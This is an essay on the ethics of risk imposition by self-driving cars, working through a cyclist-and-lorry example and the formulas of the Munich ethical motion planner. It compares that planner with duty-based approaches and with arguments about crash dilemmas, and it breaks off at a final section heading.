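# Imposing risk versus choosing outcomes in the ethics of autonomous agents

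## What separates imposing a risk from choosing an outcome?

The ethics of risk is the study, within moral philosophy, of when one person may expose another to a chance of harm. The field is young, since moral philosophers long worked with examples in which the outcome of each action is known, and left probabilities to decision theory, the study of how to choose well given one's values. Self-driving cars have made the subject practical, because engineers have to program how much room the cars leave cyclists and pedestrians. A self-driving car's actions give several people different chances of injury, but the car hardly ever chooses who will be injured.

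The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares two people who throw bricks from a high building. One aims at somebody below, and the other doesn't check whether anybody is there. The person who takes aim has chosen an outcome, which is hitting somebody. The careless thrower has chosen only to throw a brick, though the throw puts a stranger in danger. The likelihood of a hit doesn't explain the difference, because a poor shot aiming at one pedestrian may well be less likely to hurt anyone than a careless person above a crowded pavement. Most people would still think the two had done different kinds of wrong.

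### The basic terms

"Risk" has several meanings in ordinary speech. Lung cancer is a risk that smokers face, smoking is itself a health risk, and the risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life is about 50%. Engineers mostly use a narrower sense, which became established in risk analysis after an influential study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975. In this sense risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, gives the example of a reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people. The risk is one expected death. (The trolley problem of the title is a thought experiment about steering a runaway tram away from five people and onto one.)

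The probability and severity of a harm are both harder to determine than multiplying them suggests. In *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations*, Placani and Broadhead set out two broad readings of probability. On the objective reading, a probability is a frequency, such as the share of all similar overtakings that end in a collision. On the subjective reading, it is somebody's degree of belief. A frequency requires a class of similar cases, but any single overtaking belongs to many such classes (all overtakings, those on wet roads, those at dusk), each with its own collision rate. Placani and Broadhead report no established way to choose among them. Severity is also hard to measure, since people disagree about how to compare, say, an early death with a lifelong disability.

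A risk imposition is an act that raises another person's chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. The outcome is what happens after the decision, not what was likely or what the agent aimed for. A driver who runs a red light and encounters nobody may still have imposed a risk, even though the outcome is harmless.

Harms also differ in whether the agent intends them. An intended harm is the agent's goal or a means to that goal. A side effect is a harm that the agent foresees but that is neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism (the family of theories that judge acts by their consequences) gives the example of Carol, who notices that her hamburger meat is rotten but feeds it to her children anyway, because she does not want to buy more and hopes they will be fine. When they fall ill, their illness is a side effect of saving a little money. If she had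 fed them the meat to make them ill, perhaps to get out of a family visit, their illness would have been an intended harm. The doctrine of double effect, a disputed principle, holds that a harm that is impermissible as a means may be permissible as a proportionate side effect.

A choice can be judged ex ante, by its prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by the outcome itself. In Reducing Suffering's online essay *Instrumental judgment and expectational consequentialism*, Bob chooses between two medical procedures for a patient. One causes ten minutes of pain for certain. The other has a 10% chance of causing twenty minutes of pain and otherwise causes none, so the expected pain is two minutes. Bob picks the second because its expected pain is lower, but the patient is unlucky and suffers for twenty minutes. Bob chose well ex ante, although ex post the patient suffered ten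 minutes more than necessary.

### Result, evidence and aim

Bob's case already involves two standards for judging a decision, the actual result and the evidence available at the time. The agent's aim is a third. The three usually agree, so people seldom notice that they are using more than one, but any of them can conflict with the others.

In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager. She means well and has good evidence that the ticket will help, but the bus has a freak accident and the teenager dies. If results alone determine what is right, Alice acted wrongly. Some utilitarians accept this and call it blameless wrongdoing, while their opponents think it absurd enough to reject the theory.

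The evidence can also count against a decision when the intentions and the outcome do not. Suppose officials must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single very heavy load crosses it, and without the work there is a 50% chance that the bridge will fall. They skip the work and the bridge holds. Nobody wished any harm and none occurred, but the decision looks reckless on the evidence, and most people would judge it that way.

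An act done with a bad aim can do a great deal of good. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not knowing everything that matters* describes an adult who snatches a baby's candy and throws it in the dirt for fun. The candy contains a deadly poison, so the adult unknowingly saves the child's life. Suppose the wrapper carried a warning that the adult never bothered to read. Then the available evidence, like the outcome, favoured taking the candy, and only the adult's aim is open to criticism.

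The philosopher Derek Parfit held that "wrong" has a different sense for each kind of failure. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong if the agent believed what the evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong if the agent's actual beliefs were true. This last sense is close to the standard of aim, but not identical to it. Carol correctly believes that the meat is rotten, so what she does is wrong in the belief-relative sense even though she does not aim to make anyone ill.

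Anyone applying the evidence standard must also decide whose evidence counts. Carol's husband, another Bob, would have seen the rot on the meat if he had been paying attention. Their son Don knows too little about food to realize that rotten meat is dangerous, though anyone better informed could have told him. Self-driving cars raise the same question. We may judge a car's manoeuvre before a crash differently depending on whether we consider what its software registered, what better software could have registered using the same sensors, or what a better-equipped car would have detected.

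### The cyclist and the lorry

A car with one passenger is driving itself along a two-way road. A cyclist is riding near the right-hand kerb, a lorry is coming the other way, and the car is about to pass between them. It can keep left, closer to the lorry, or keep right, closer to the cyclist. Either way it will almost certainly get through without touching anything.

The numbers below are invented, but they have the form that planning software uses. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) multiplies the probability of each collision by an estimate of personal injury, from 0 for no harm to 1 for the greatest possible harm. In this example, hitting the cyclist causes the cyclist a harm of 0.6, and hitting the lorry causes the car's passenger a harm of 0.2. To keep the sums short, we assume that the lorry's driver is never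 hurt and that the passenger is hurt only in a collision with the lorry.

| Per 100,000 passes | Keep left | Keep right |
|---|---|---|
| Expected collisions with the cyclist | 1 | 4 |
| Expected collisions with the lorry | 6 | 1 |
| All collisions | 7 | 5 |
| Expected harm to the cyclist | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Expected harm to the passenger | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Total expected harm | 1.8 | 2.6 |

An engineer who wants as few collisions as possible will have the car keep right, which leads to 5 collisions in 100,000 rather than 7, while one who wants as little expected harm as possible will have it keep left, which lowers expected harm from 2.6 to 1.8. Keeping left avoids three collisions with the cyclist but adds five with the lorry, so it does less expected harm whenever a struck cyclist suffers more than five-thirds as much as the passenger would. Here the cyclist suffers three times as much, 0.6 against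 0.2. If the lorry were moving fast enough to raise the passenger's figure to 0.4, the ratio would fall to 1.5, and keeping right would do less expected harm.

The totals also don't show who carries the risk. Keeping left puts two-thirds of the expected harm on the passenger, who benefits from the trip, while keeping right puts more than nine-tenths on the cyclist, who gets nothing from it. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) note in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that an automated vehicle's actions redistribute risk among road users, and that a collision can be far more severe for one party than for the other. The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan similarly says in Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem* that a car's lane position, or how aggressively it overtakes, can shift risk between cyclists and passengers.

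Suppose the car keeps left and clips the lorry, and the passenger breaks a wrist, which nobody intended. Judged by the result, keeping left was a mistake, since keeping right would almost certainly have hurt nobody. But on the evidence available beforehand, it was the better choice for anyone who wants to minimise expected harm, and the worse one for anyone who wants to minimise the chance of a collision. Now suppose the car keeps right and everyone gets home. Nothing about the result was bad, but for a few seconds the cyclist, probably without knowing it, bore four times the chance of being hit.

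### When software makes the choice

A human driver passes a cyclist by habit and feel, and may be unable to explain afterwards why the car was so far to the right. Goodall observes that automation replaces this instinct with software logic, which programmers may write years before a crash. Programmers have time to think the choice over, so they can't use a startled driver's excuse of having had only a split second to react.

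The choice may also be numerical. Goodall reproduces a table from a patent awarded to Google. It covers a car that is stuck behind a lorry and could change lanes to see the traffic light better. The table gives hitting a pedestrian a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, for a penalty of 1. A rear-end collision has a magnitude of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03%, for a penalty of 3. Losing the information from a camera in its current position also has a penalty of 1, because it is less serious but much more likely than hitting the pedestrian. Goodall warns that the magnitudes are only examples and may never have been used on a road. Still, a human driver has no such table, and any planner that uses a cost function, a formula that scores candidate paths so that the software can choose the one with the lowest score, has to contain something like it.

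Numbers of this kind can leave a record that investigators could use after a crash or near miss to trace why the vehicle acted as it did. Goodall counts this as an advantage of explicit risk calculation over opaque machine-learning systems, so whether a usable record exists depends on how the engineers built the planner. Where it does, the evidence standard is much easier to apply to the vehicle than to people, whose memories of what they saw and expected are poor and often self-serving.

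Repetition also matters, because a software rule governs every car that runs it, while one driver's habit of keeping right affects only the cyclists that driver meets. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the robotaxi company had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites regulatory data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. At that scale, a one-in-100,000 event is no longer remote, and a slight preference for one side of the lane changes how many cyclists get hurt.

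Repetition may change which choice is reasonable. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whether a machine acts as a proxy for its user, who faces one situation at a time, or for the designers and regulators, who decide thousands of situations at once. In a shorter essay, Thoma imagines a rescue centre that can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. For a single call, choosing the certain rescue seems defensible. But a designer who must set one policy for a hundred independent calls of this kind can expect to save 150 people by always taking the gamble, against 100 by never taking it, with less than a 0.5% chance of doing worse, so always choosing the certain rescue looks hard to justify. Thoma does not think it is obvious which standpoint should take priority,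 and allows that the answer may vary by use.

### The main positions

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most good. Actualists among them judge the car's pass by its actual outcome, while others judge it by expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, which in the example favours keeping left if harm is all that counts. Rights theorists hold that the cyclist has a claim not to be exposed to risk by others, though this claim must often give way if anyone is to drive at all. Deontologists, who base ethics on duties, extend the duty not to harm people to cover imposing unreasonable risks on them. Contractualists ask whether an act or policy is justifiable to each person, but disagree about whether to ask this ex ante or ex post; *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends the ex post view as viable. The philosopher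 Sven Ove Hansson would accept a risk to the cyclist if it belongs to a fair system of exchanged risks and benefits that works to the cyclist's advantage. Defenders of double effect first ask whether the harm is a goal or a means, and then whether it is proportionate.

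## How does a motion planner weigh the chance of a collision?

A motion planner is the software that chooses a vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published in February 2023 is a useful example because its formulas and code are public, so anyone can see where the value judgements come in. Ten times a second, it generates a set of candidate paths and calculates the risk each path would impose on each person nearby. It sets aside paths that are too dangerous, scores the rest with a cost function, and follows the one with the lowest score until the next round.

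### From candidate paths to collision probabilities

The Munich planner generates candidate paths by combining different ways of speeding up or slowing down with different sideways shifts. For the car between the cyclist and the lorry, some of these paths keep left, some keep right, and others stay behind the cyclist.

How dangerous a path is depends on where everybody else will be, which nobody knows for certain. The planner therefore uses a neural network to predict it. The network's inputs are up to two seconds of a road user's past positions, the past positions of others nearby, and an image of the road layout. For each tenth of a second ahead, the network produces an expected position and a spread around it, in the form of a two-dimensional bell curve. The cyclist's future is a cloud of possible positions, dense in the middle and thin at the edges. The probability of a collision at a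 given moment is roughly the share of that cloud that lies inside the car's outline:

$$p \approx \int_{y_1}^{y_2}\int_{x_1}^{x_2} f(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

Here *f* is the density of the cloud, and the limits of the integral are the edges of the car. The other road user isn't a single point either, so the planner adds separate clouds for its front and rear.

These probabilities are less accurate than they look. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, points out that a bell curve extends without limit, so it assigns some probability to places the other vehicle could never be, such as beyond the side of the road. That leaves too little probability on the road itself, so the planner underestimates the chance of a collision. The calculation also covers only uncertainty about what other people will do next. If the sensors place the cyclist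 half a metre from the true position, the formula doesn't account for the error. Both weaknesses matter in the cyclist example, where the choice depends on a few collisions in 100,000. Events that rare lie far out in the tail of the bell curve, where a small error in the curve's shape can change the estimated probability severalfold.

### How much a collision would hurt

The planner next estimates how badly each party would fare in each possible collision. It starts with the sudden change in velocity that the impact would cause, which for party A is

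$$\Delta v_A = v_{\text{rel}}\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B},\qquad v_{\text{rel}}^2 = v_B^2+v_A^2-2\cos\alpha\;v_Av_B$$

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed, *α* is the angle between the two directions of travel and *v*<sub>rel</sub> is the speed of the two parties relative to each other. Suppose a car weighing 1,500 kg and travelling at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who is riding at 20 km/h and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's velocity changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. In a collision between the car and a heavy lorry, it is the car that undergoes most of the change.

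A second formula converts the change in velocity into the planner's harm score:

$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z = c_{\text{area}}+c_1\Delta v-c_0$$

The designers fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for vulnerable road users, meaning pedestrians, cyclists and others without a vehicle body to protect them. The constant *c*<sub>area</sub> depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. In the raw data, a crash on the driver's side looked worse than the same crash on the passenger's side only because the driver's seat is occupied more often. The designers made the figures symmetrical so that the planner wouldn't treat the passenger's side as the better side to hit.

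*H* is the estimated probability of a serious injury or worse, defined as grade three or above on a standard medical scale. A harm of 0.6 for the cyclist means a 60% chance of such an injury if the car hits the bicycle. A badly broken leg and a death count equally. Geisslinger and colleagues did not want to rule on whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, so the planner rates two paths as equally harmful if they carry the same chance of serious injury or worse, even if one is much more likely to kill. The researchers also left out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender.

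The planner multiplies the collision probability by the harm to get a risk for each person at each moment along the path. It then keeps only the highest value, *R* = max(*pH*). It doesn't add the risks from different moments, because the chance of hitting the cyclist one second from now and the chance of hitting them a tenth of a second later are largely the chance of the same collision.

### The limit on acceptable risk

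The planner sorts the candidate paths into four levels before scoring them. The lowest level contains paths that the car physically can't follow, and the next contains paths on which the planner predicts a collision. The third contains paths that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, *R*<sub>max</sub>, and the highest contains the valid paths. The planner always chooses from the highest level that has any paths in it, so it exceeds *R*<sub>max</sub> only when there are no valid paths.

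In the cyclist example, the threshold alone can determine what the car does. If it is 3 in 100,000, both ways of passing are valid and the planner uses the scores to choose between them. At 2 in 100,000, keeping right is no longer valid, because it imposes a risk of 2.4 in 100,000 on the cyclist. At 1 in 100,000, keeping left is also invalid, because the passenger's risk is 1.2 in 100,000, so the car has to wait behind the bicycle. With a threshold of zero, the car could hardly move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

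Geisslinger and colleagues leave the value open and think society should settle it. They note that speed limits and safe-distance rules already trade risk against traffic flow without putting a number on it. They see the safety level of human drivers as a starting point, but expect the public to demand considerably more of a machine.

When at least one path is valid, the planner also scores paths on journey time and comfort, so it may choose a slightly riskier path that arrives sooner, as long as the risk stays below the threshold. When no path is valid, it scores paths on risk alone.

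### Scoring the remaining paths

The risk part of the score combines four principles. The first three, for *n* people, are

$$J_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i \qquad J_E=\frac{\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|}{n(n-1)/2} \qquad J_M=\left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}$$

*J*<sub>B</sub> is the mean risk. Minimising it also minimises total risk, as a utilitarian would want, and the designers call this the Bayes principle. The equality term *J*<sub>E</sub> is the average difference in risk between any two people. *J*<sub>M</sub> is the maximin term, which depends on the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely that harm is. The remaining principle is responsibility:

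$$J_R=\sum_i r_iR_i,\qquad 0\le r_i<1$$

Here *r* is how responsible a person is for the danger, and the higher it is, the less weight the planner gives to that person's risk. To assign responsibility, the planner calculates the area that each road user can physically and legally reach. If a collision would happen outside a cyclist's area, for example because the cyclist had ridden through a red light, the cyclist is responsible for it. Motorised road users also get a small *r* whatever they do, because their mass and speed create most of the danger in traffic. One purpose of the term is to discourage pedestrians who know that automated cars will stop from stepping out in front of them.

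In Geisslinger's final version, the whole risk score is

$$J_{\text{Risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-\frac{w_B}{n}J_R$$

with each *w* setting the weight of a principle. The division by *n* in the last term is easy to overlook, and the July 2022 preprint by Geisslinger and colleagues doesn't have it. Without it, when two people are involved, a responsibility of one half cancels that person's share of the mean risk completely, and with anything higher the planner's score improves as that person's danger grows. Dividing by *n* prevents this. (Another preprint has *J*<sub>B</sub> in the last place where *J*<sub>R</sub> belongs. This must be a misprint, because the mean risk would then cancel itself out.)

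In the cyclist example, keeping left imposes a risk of 0.6 on the cyclist and 1.2 on the passenger, and keeping right imposes 2.4 on the cyclist and 0.2 on the passenger. Suppose the cyclist has broken a rule and gets a responsibility of one half, while the passenger gets none.

| Score per 100,000 passes | Keep left | Keep right | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean risk | 0.90 | 1.30 | left |
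| Mean risk, cyclist's risk at half weight | 0.75 | 0.70 | right |
| The same, plus equality at equal weight | 1.35 | 2.90 | left |

The planner's choice changes twice, even though the situation on the road stays the same. Accounting for responsibility moves the choice to the right once *r* passes 4/9 (about 0.44). Accounting for equality moves it back, even when equality gets only a little over 3% of the weight given to mean risk, because keeping right leaves such a large gap in risk between the two people.

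The maximin term is the same for both paths, even though a collision is four times as likely on the right, because it depends only on the worst possible harm. The car might hit the cyclist on either path, so that harm is 0.6 on both. The exponent *γ* scales the term down because harms are so much larger than risks. To bring 0.6 down to the order of 1 in 100,000, *γ* has to be about 22. With an exponent that large, reducing the worst harm from 0.6 to 0.5 shrinks the term more than fiftyfold, so small errors in the harm estimate can outweigh everything else in the score.

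The equality term can make the planner prefer a path that is worse for one person and better for no one. If we ignore responsibility and weight mean risk and equality equally, keeping left scores 0.9 plus 0.6, or 1.5. A third path, on which the passenger's risk stays at 1.2 and the cyclist's doubles to 1.2, scores only 1.2 because the gap has closed, so the planner prefers it. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Levelling down can happen here whenever equality has more than half the weight of mean risk.

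### What the simulations tested

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios in towns, on rural roads and on motorways. They took some scenarios from recordings of real traffic and designed others by hand to be dangerous. They compared the ethical planner with a "selfish" planner, which minimises only the risk to its own vehicle, and a standard planner, which doesn't calculate risk at all. The ethical planner's principles all had equal weight, which is enough for levelling down to occur.

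Most risks in the scenarios were close to zero under all three planners, so the comparison used the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Both planners that calculated risk exposed every group to less of it than the standard planner did. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner kept the risk to its own vehicle at a similar level and clearly lowered the risk to other people, especially vulnerable road users. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore the highest risks, because they suffer more harm in any given collision.

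The collisions in the simulations are weaker evidence. They broadly matched the risk figures, but total harm to other road users as a whole was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The discrepancy still deserves some weight, because the risk figures come from the same model whose estimates the planner was minimising, while the collisions are at least a partly independent check.

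The designers left the responsibility term out of the test because the simulated road users followed fixed courses and did not react to the car. This is unfortunate, because responsibility is probably the hardest of the principles to apply. Geisslinger and colleagues mention the difference between a pedestrian who runs into the street carelessly and one who is running from an attacker. Geisslinger adds the case of a vehicle that swerves to avoid another vehicle outside the automated car's view. The planner could assign responsibility to the swerving driver for a sensible reaction.

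Geisslinger later repeated the 2,000 scenarios with weights taken from an online survey of 247 people, who gave most weight to reducing total risk and less to equality. Risk again shifted from vulnerable road users, such as cyclists, to the automated vehicle, and their risk fell proportionally more than the vehicle's rose. The equality term, which permits levelling down, seemed to contribute most to this shift. Adding the risk threshold reduced risk but changed its distribution only slightly. All of these results come from simulation. According to the university's own announcement (TUM, 2023), a road test with the research vehicle EDGAR was still to come.

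### Who chooses the principles?

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, which appeared in the journal that had published the planner. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, they object that the designers took some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose one another. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, describe the objection as being that the designers aren't transparent about how they selected the principles, how the planner should resolve conflicts, or how its decisions fit the law and what society expects.

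Maximin is plausibly a principle used out of context. The designers take it from the philosopher John Rawls, whose argument was about the basic institutions of a society, which shape people's whole lives. It is far from obvious that the same reasoning applies to two seconds of overtaking.

The designers accept that the principles conflict. Geisslinger gives three invented cases in which a single principle, used alone, gives a strange result. In one, two people can either both suffer the greatest possible harm for certain, or both face almost no risk, with one very slightly worse off than the other. Equality alone favours the first option because the harms are equal. In another, one option harms two people by 0.6 and 0.5 for certain, and the other gives each a 50% chance of a harm of 1. Maximin picks the certain harms, although the expected harm is higher. Geisslinger concludes that the planner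 needs several principles to correct one another. That is a reasonable argument for using more than one principle, but it doesn't show how much weight each should get.

The thesis lists ten candidate principles from the literature and gives reasons for leaving some out. It excludes egoism and altruism because both require the planner to know which person is its own passenger, and Rawls's test of fairness rules out that knowledge. It excludes choosing at random because rejecting the path that looks best would be hard to justify. Geisslinger concedes that this method of selection can't guarantee completeness.

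In *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge (2024) come closest to addressing such conflicts. They expect inconsistencies whenever a system combines several ethical theories, and say that people can resolve them by accepting trade-offs or by ranking or weighting the principles. They thereby concede much of Kirchmair and Paulo's point, because whoever sets the weights now makes the moral decision.

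The choice of weights can change which maneuver scores best, as a simulation by Suryana and colleagues shows. In it, an automated car follows a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal. They scored four options by how well each served a policymaker who cares about the traffic rules, a driver who wants to make progress, and a cyclist who wants space and dislikes having a car behind. With equal weights, overtaking illegally with the smallest gap scored best and staying behind scored worst. Other weights favored other options. Few cyclists would regard the closest pass as an even-handed result, even though equal weighting sounds neutral.

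### Whose estimate of the risk?

Every number in the Munich planner is the automated car's own estimate. Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the same encounter can carry a different risk from another person's point of view. A car that overtakes through a driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead may correctly calculate that it has plenty of room, but the manoeuvre is dangerous from the perspective of the other driver, who didn't see it coming.

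Critics of the Munich planner say it misses two asymmetries. The first is that a collision harms some road users more than others. This criticism seems unfair, because the planner's harm formula already gives a cyclist and a car very different values. The second is uncertainty, and here the critics are right. The planner predicts what other people will do but doesn't account for how well those people can predict the car.

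Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that can minimise the risk to the car itself ("egoistic"), the risk to everybody else ("altruistic"), or the average of the two ("collective"). They tested it in 683 simulated scenarios at T-junctions, at merging points and on a motorway. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one increased the risk to the automated vehicle by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk per other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic setting had the highest total risk because it put so much risk on the car.

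At one simulated junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of another vehicle, while the collective and altruistic cars stopped to let it pass. The collective setting could also make the car bolder. When merging, it accelerated into a narrow gap between vehicles if their drivers could predict it well, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back if they were less sure what it would do.

These percentages describe changes in the planner's own risk score, which should improve when the planner minimises it. The car also can't observe what other drivers expect it to do. Tolksdorf and colleagues chose three levels of uncertainty by hand because models of how other road users predict an automated car are still at an early stage, and the simulated traffic again didn't react. Their study gives good evidence that the choice of perspective changes how a car drives, but much weaker evidence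 about how many injuries that choice would prevent.

The measure also treats risk less as a frequency of collisions and more as somebody's degree of belief. If the car has correctly calculated that it will miss a startled driver by a metre, part of the risk that the collective setting reduces is the driver's uncertainty. That uncertainty may well be worth reducing, since startled drivers brake and swerve, but it isn't the same as the chance of being hit.

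### Duties and safe distances

Some engineers think that cars shouldn't weigh one person's risk against another's. One of them, Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering, explains an alternative in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). He and collaborators at Ford based it on traffic law and how courts interpret it. A driver owes a duty of care to everyone else on the road, and fulfils it by obeying the traffic rules except where breaking one is necessary to avoid a collision. Gerdes thinks an automated car should do the same. It may cross a double yellow line to avoid a bicycle if nothing is coming the other way, but it may not swerve into a car whose driver is obeying the law.

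Under Gerdes's rule, an automated car still owes a duty of care to someone who breaks the rules, for example by running a red light. It must do everything physically possible to avoid a collision with that person without involving anyone else, but it can't protect them by putting a bystander at even a small risk. The Munich planner would instead give the offender's risk less weight and compare it with everybody else's.

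Responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS, also does not compare people's injuries. It is a set of rules for keeping distances around the car, chosen so that there would be no collisions if everybody followed them. As Gerdes notes, RSS does not explicitly cover a collision that the car can no longer avoid. The car will still act in that situation, whether its designers planned the action or it follows from the other rules.

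Gerdes's main argument against calculating is that nobody can do it reliably, because too much about a collision is unknowable in advance, including how the people involved will react. Geisslinger admits that an automated car doesn't know how many people are in another vehicle or where they are sitting. The argument is strongest for a single emergency and weaker for everyday lane position. An estimate too rough to decide one crash may still show which lane position injures fewer cyclists over millions of passes, provided the errors aren't all in the same direction.

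The duty approach doesn't fully settle the case of the cyclist and the lorry. Nobody has broken a rule, so there is no offender with whom to resolve the conflict. If the road is too narrow for the car to keep a proper distance from both, it must wait. If there is room to spare, the car satisfies its duties wherever it drives within that room, and the duties don't determine who gets the extra half-metre. Whoever sets the distances, deciding for instance that a cyclist needs a metre and a half instead of one, is also judging how often cyclists wobble and how much it matters, even if no probability appears in the code.

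Geisslinger also worries that a car designed only around responsibility may put avoiding blame ahead of avoiding accidents. This concern applies less to Gerdes's version, which requires the car to protect even people who are in the wrong.

Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, also argues for a simple rule, that a car should by default brake instead of swerving when a crash is imminent. But Hölzer warns against judging a system by its total number of crashes, because that number can fall while danger shifts from people in cars to people outside them. The warning applies as much to a car that brakes and keeps its distance as to one that calculates risk.

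### What companies build, and what a network learns

Patents give some idea of what companies have considered, but they are poor evidence of what the companies' cars do on the road. Poszler and colleagues describe a patent that Google released in 2014 for positioning a car to minimise the risk to its passengers, without considering vulnerable road users outside. In the cyclist example, a car following that rule would keep right, even though this quadruples the cyclist's risk. Later Google patents also include the risk to pedestrians.

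Ford was using the work with Gerdes to write requirements for automated vehicles in 2023. Gerdes reports that manufacturers reject the idea of weighing lives and say they are programming their cars to be safe. Poszler and colleagues observe that car companies prefer to talk about risk management and avoid the word "ethics". These descriptions don't show whether a given planner multiplies probabilities by harms or simply keeps its distance.

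Machine learning makes it harder to find out how a planner weighs risks. The Munich planner uses a neural network to predict other people's movements, but people wrote the formulas that compare the risks. Designers can also train a network to choose the path itself, for example by imitating recordings of human drivers. Such a network needn't contain a collision probability, a harm value or a weight for the cyclist that anyone could look up. If the recorded drivers moved towards the kerb whenever a lorry approached, the network will tend to do so too, even though nobody decided that it should. In guidance that Poszler and colleagues quote, the US Department of Transportation said that programming can establish an implicit decision rule with significant ethical consequences even where nobody intended an ethical rule.

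Engineers can still look for the rule in the car's behaviour. In the example, keeping right reduces the passenger's risk by 1.0 units and adds 1.8 to the cyclist's. A car that regularly keeps right is therefore driving as though harm to the cyclist counted for less than 56% of the same harm to the passenger, unless it is following some other rule, such as minimising the number of collisions of any kind. Varying the lorry's speed and the width of the road would help to distinguish these explanations. Suryana and colleagues designed their scoring method to assess the paths an existing planner produces, so it could in principle be used for this kind of test. The testers would need their own estimates of how likely and how harmful each collision was, because a network trained only to imitate drivers doesn't supply them.

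## Does planning by risk remove the crash dilemma?

A crash dilemma is a case in which a collision is certain and the vehicle can only choose whom to hit. Philosophers and journalists often model these cases on the trolley problem. In a common version, a child runs into the road in front of a tunnel, and the car must either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its passenger. The Munich planner has no special procedure for such cases, since it weighs risks the same way just before a crash as it does on a quiet road. Some engineers and philosophers conclude that the dilemma was always the wrong model.

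### The case against crash dilemmas

The tunnel case has only two options, each with a known outcome. Goodall objects that real driving seldom meets either condition. A real car could swerve as far as the tunnel wall allows, and the child might move just enough to survive. Even when a crash is certain, its result is uncertain and depends partly on age. A 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. The car's information about the scene is also uncertain. Its software may assign a 90% probability to there being a pedestrian on the pavement and a 70% probability to her running into the road.

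Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, point out that in a trolley case one person decides on the spot, while a self-driving car only carries out what a group of people decided beforehand. Trolley cases also leave out moral and legal responsibility, which nobody can ignore after a real crash. Nyholm and Smids agree with Goodall about uncertainty and go further, holding that reasoning about risks is "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes.

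The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that a car could be in a crash dilemma and still have a choice. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) summarises his argument that a car moving fast enough to face the dilemma probably lacks the control to choose, while a slower car that could choose is unlikely to face it. Himmelreich also thinks that trolley cases are about what an individual should do, whereas rules for cars have to work among people who disagree about morality. *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* (Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez) takes this further, arguing that a driver who balances safety against speed faces a moral question, while legislators who set that balance for every car face a political one.

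These objections show that a crash dilemma leaves a lot out, but designers still have to decide in advance how a car should respond to one. Nyholm and Smids themselves describe a self-driving car carrying five passengers in the path of an oncoming lorry. The car can escape only by swerving onto the pavement, where it will probably kill an elderly pedestrian. They think that failing to program the car for such a case would be unjustifiable.

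### Can risk ethics replace the older theories?

Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) go further in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, arguing that designers should build on the ethics of risk instead of deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics. In their view, fixed rules ignore probabilities and must list every unusual case, and a utilitarian car may sacrifice one person for the benefit of others. They add that if a car learns virtues from data, its decisions are hard to explain, and it learns what people commonly do, which may not be right. They say that calculating risk explicitly avoids these problems and works in every traffic situation.

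This is less of a replacement than it sounds. Minimising total risk, one of the principles they combine, is utilitarianism applied to probabilities.

They also apply their method to the trolley problem, setting every probability and every harm to 1. Total risk is then 1 for hitting one person and 5 for hitting five. The equality term is 5 either way, because each option leaves five pairs of people with unequal risks. Maximin also ties, so any positive weight on total risk makes the car hit the one person. If the five would each suffer a harm of only 0.2, total risk ties at 1, and equality and maximin both favour hitting the five. So a planner meant for everyday traffic already includes a policy for crash dilemmas, even if its designers never considered them.

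### What a dilemma can still show

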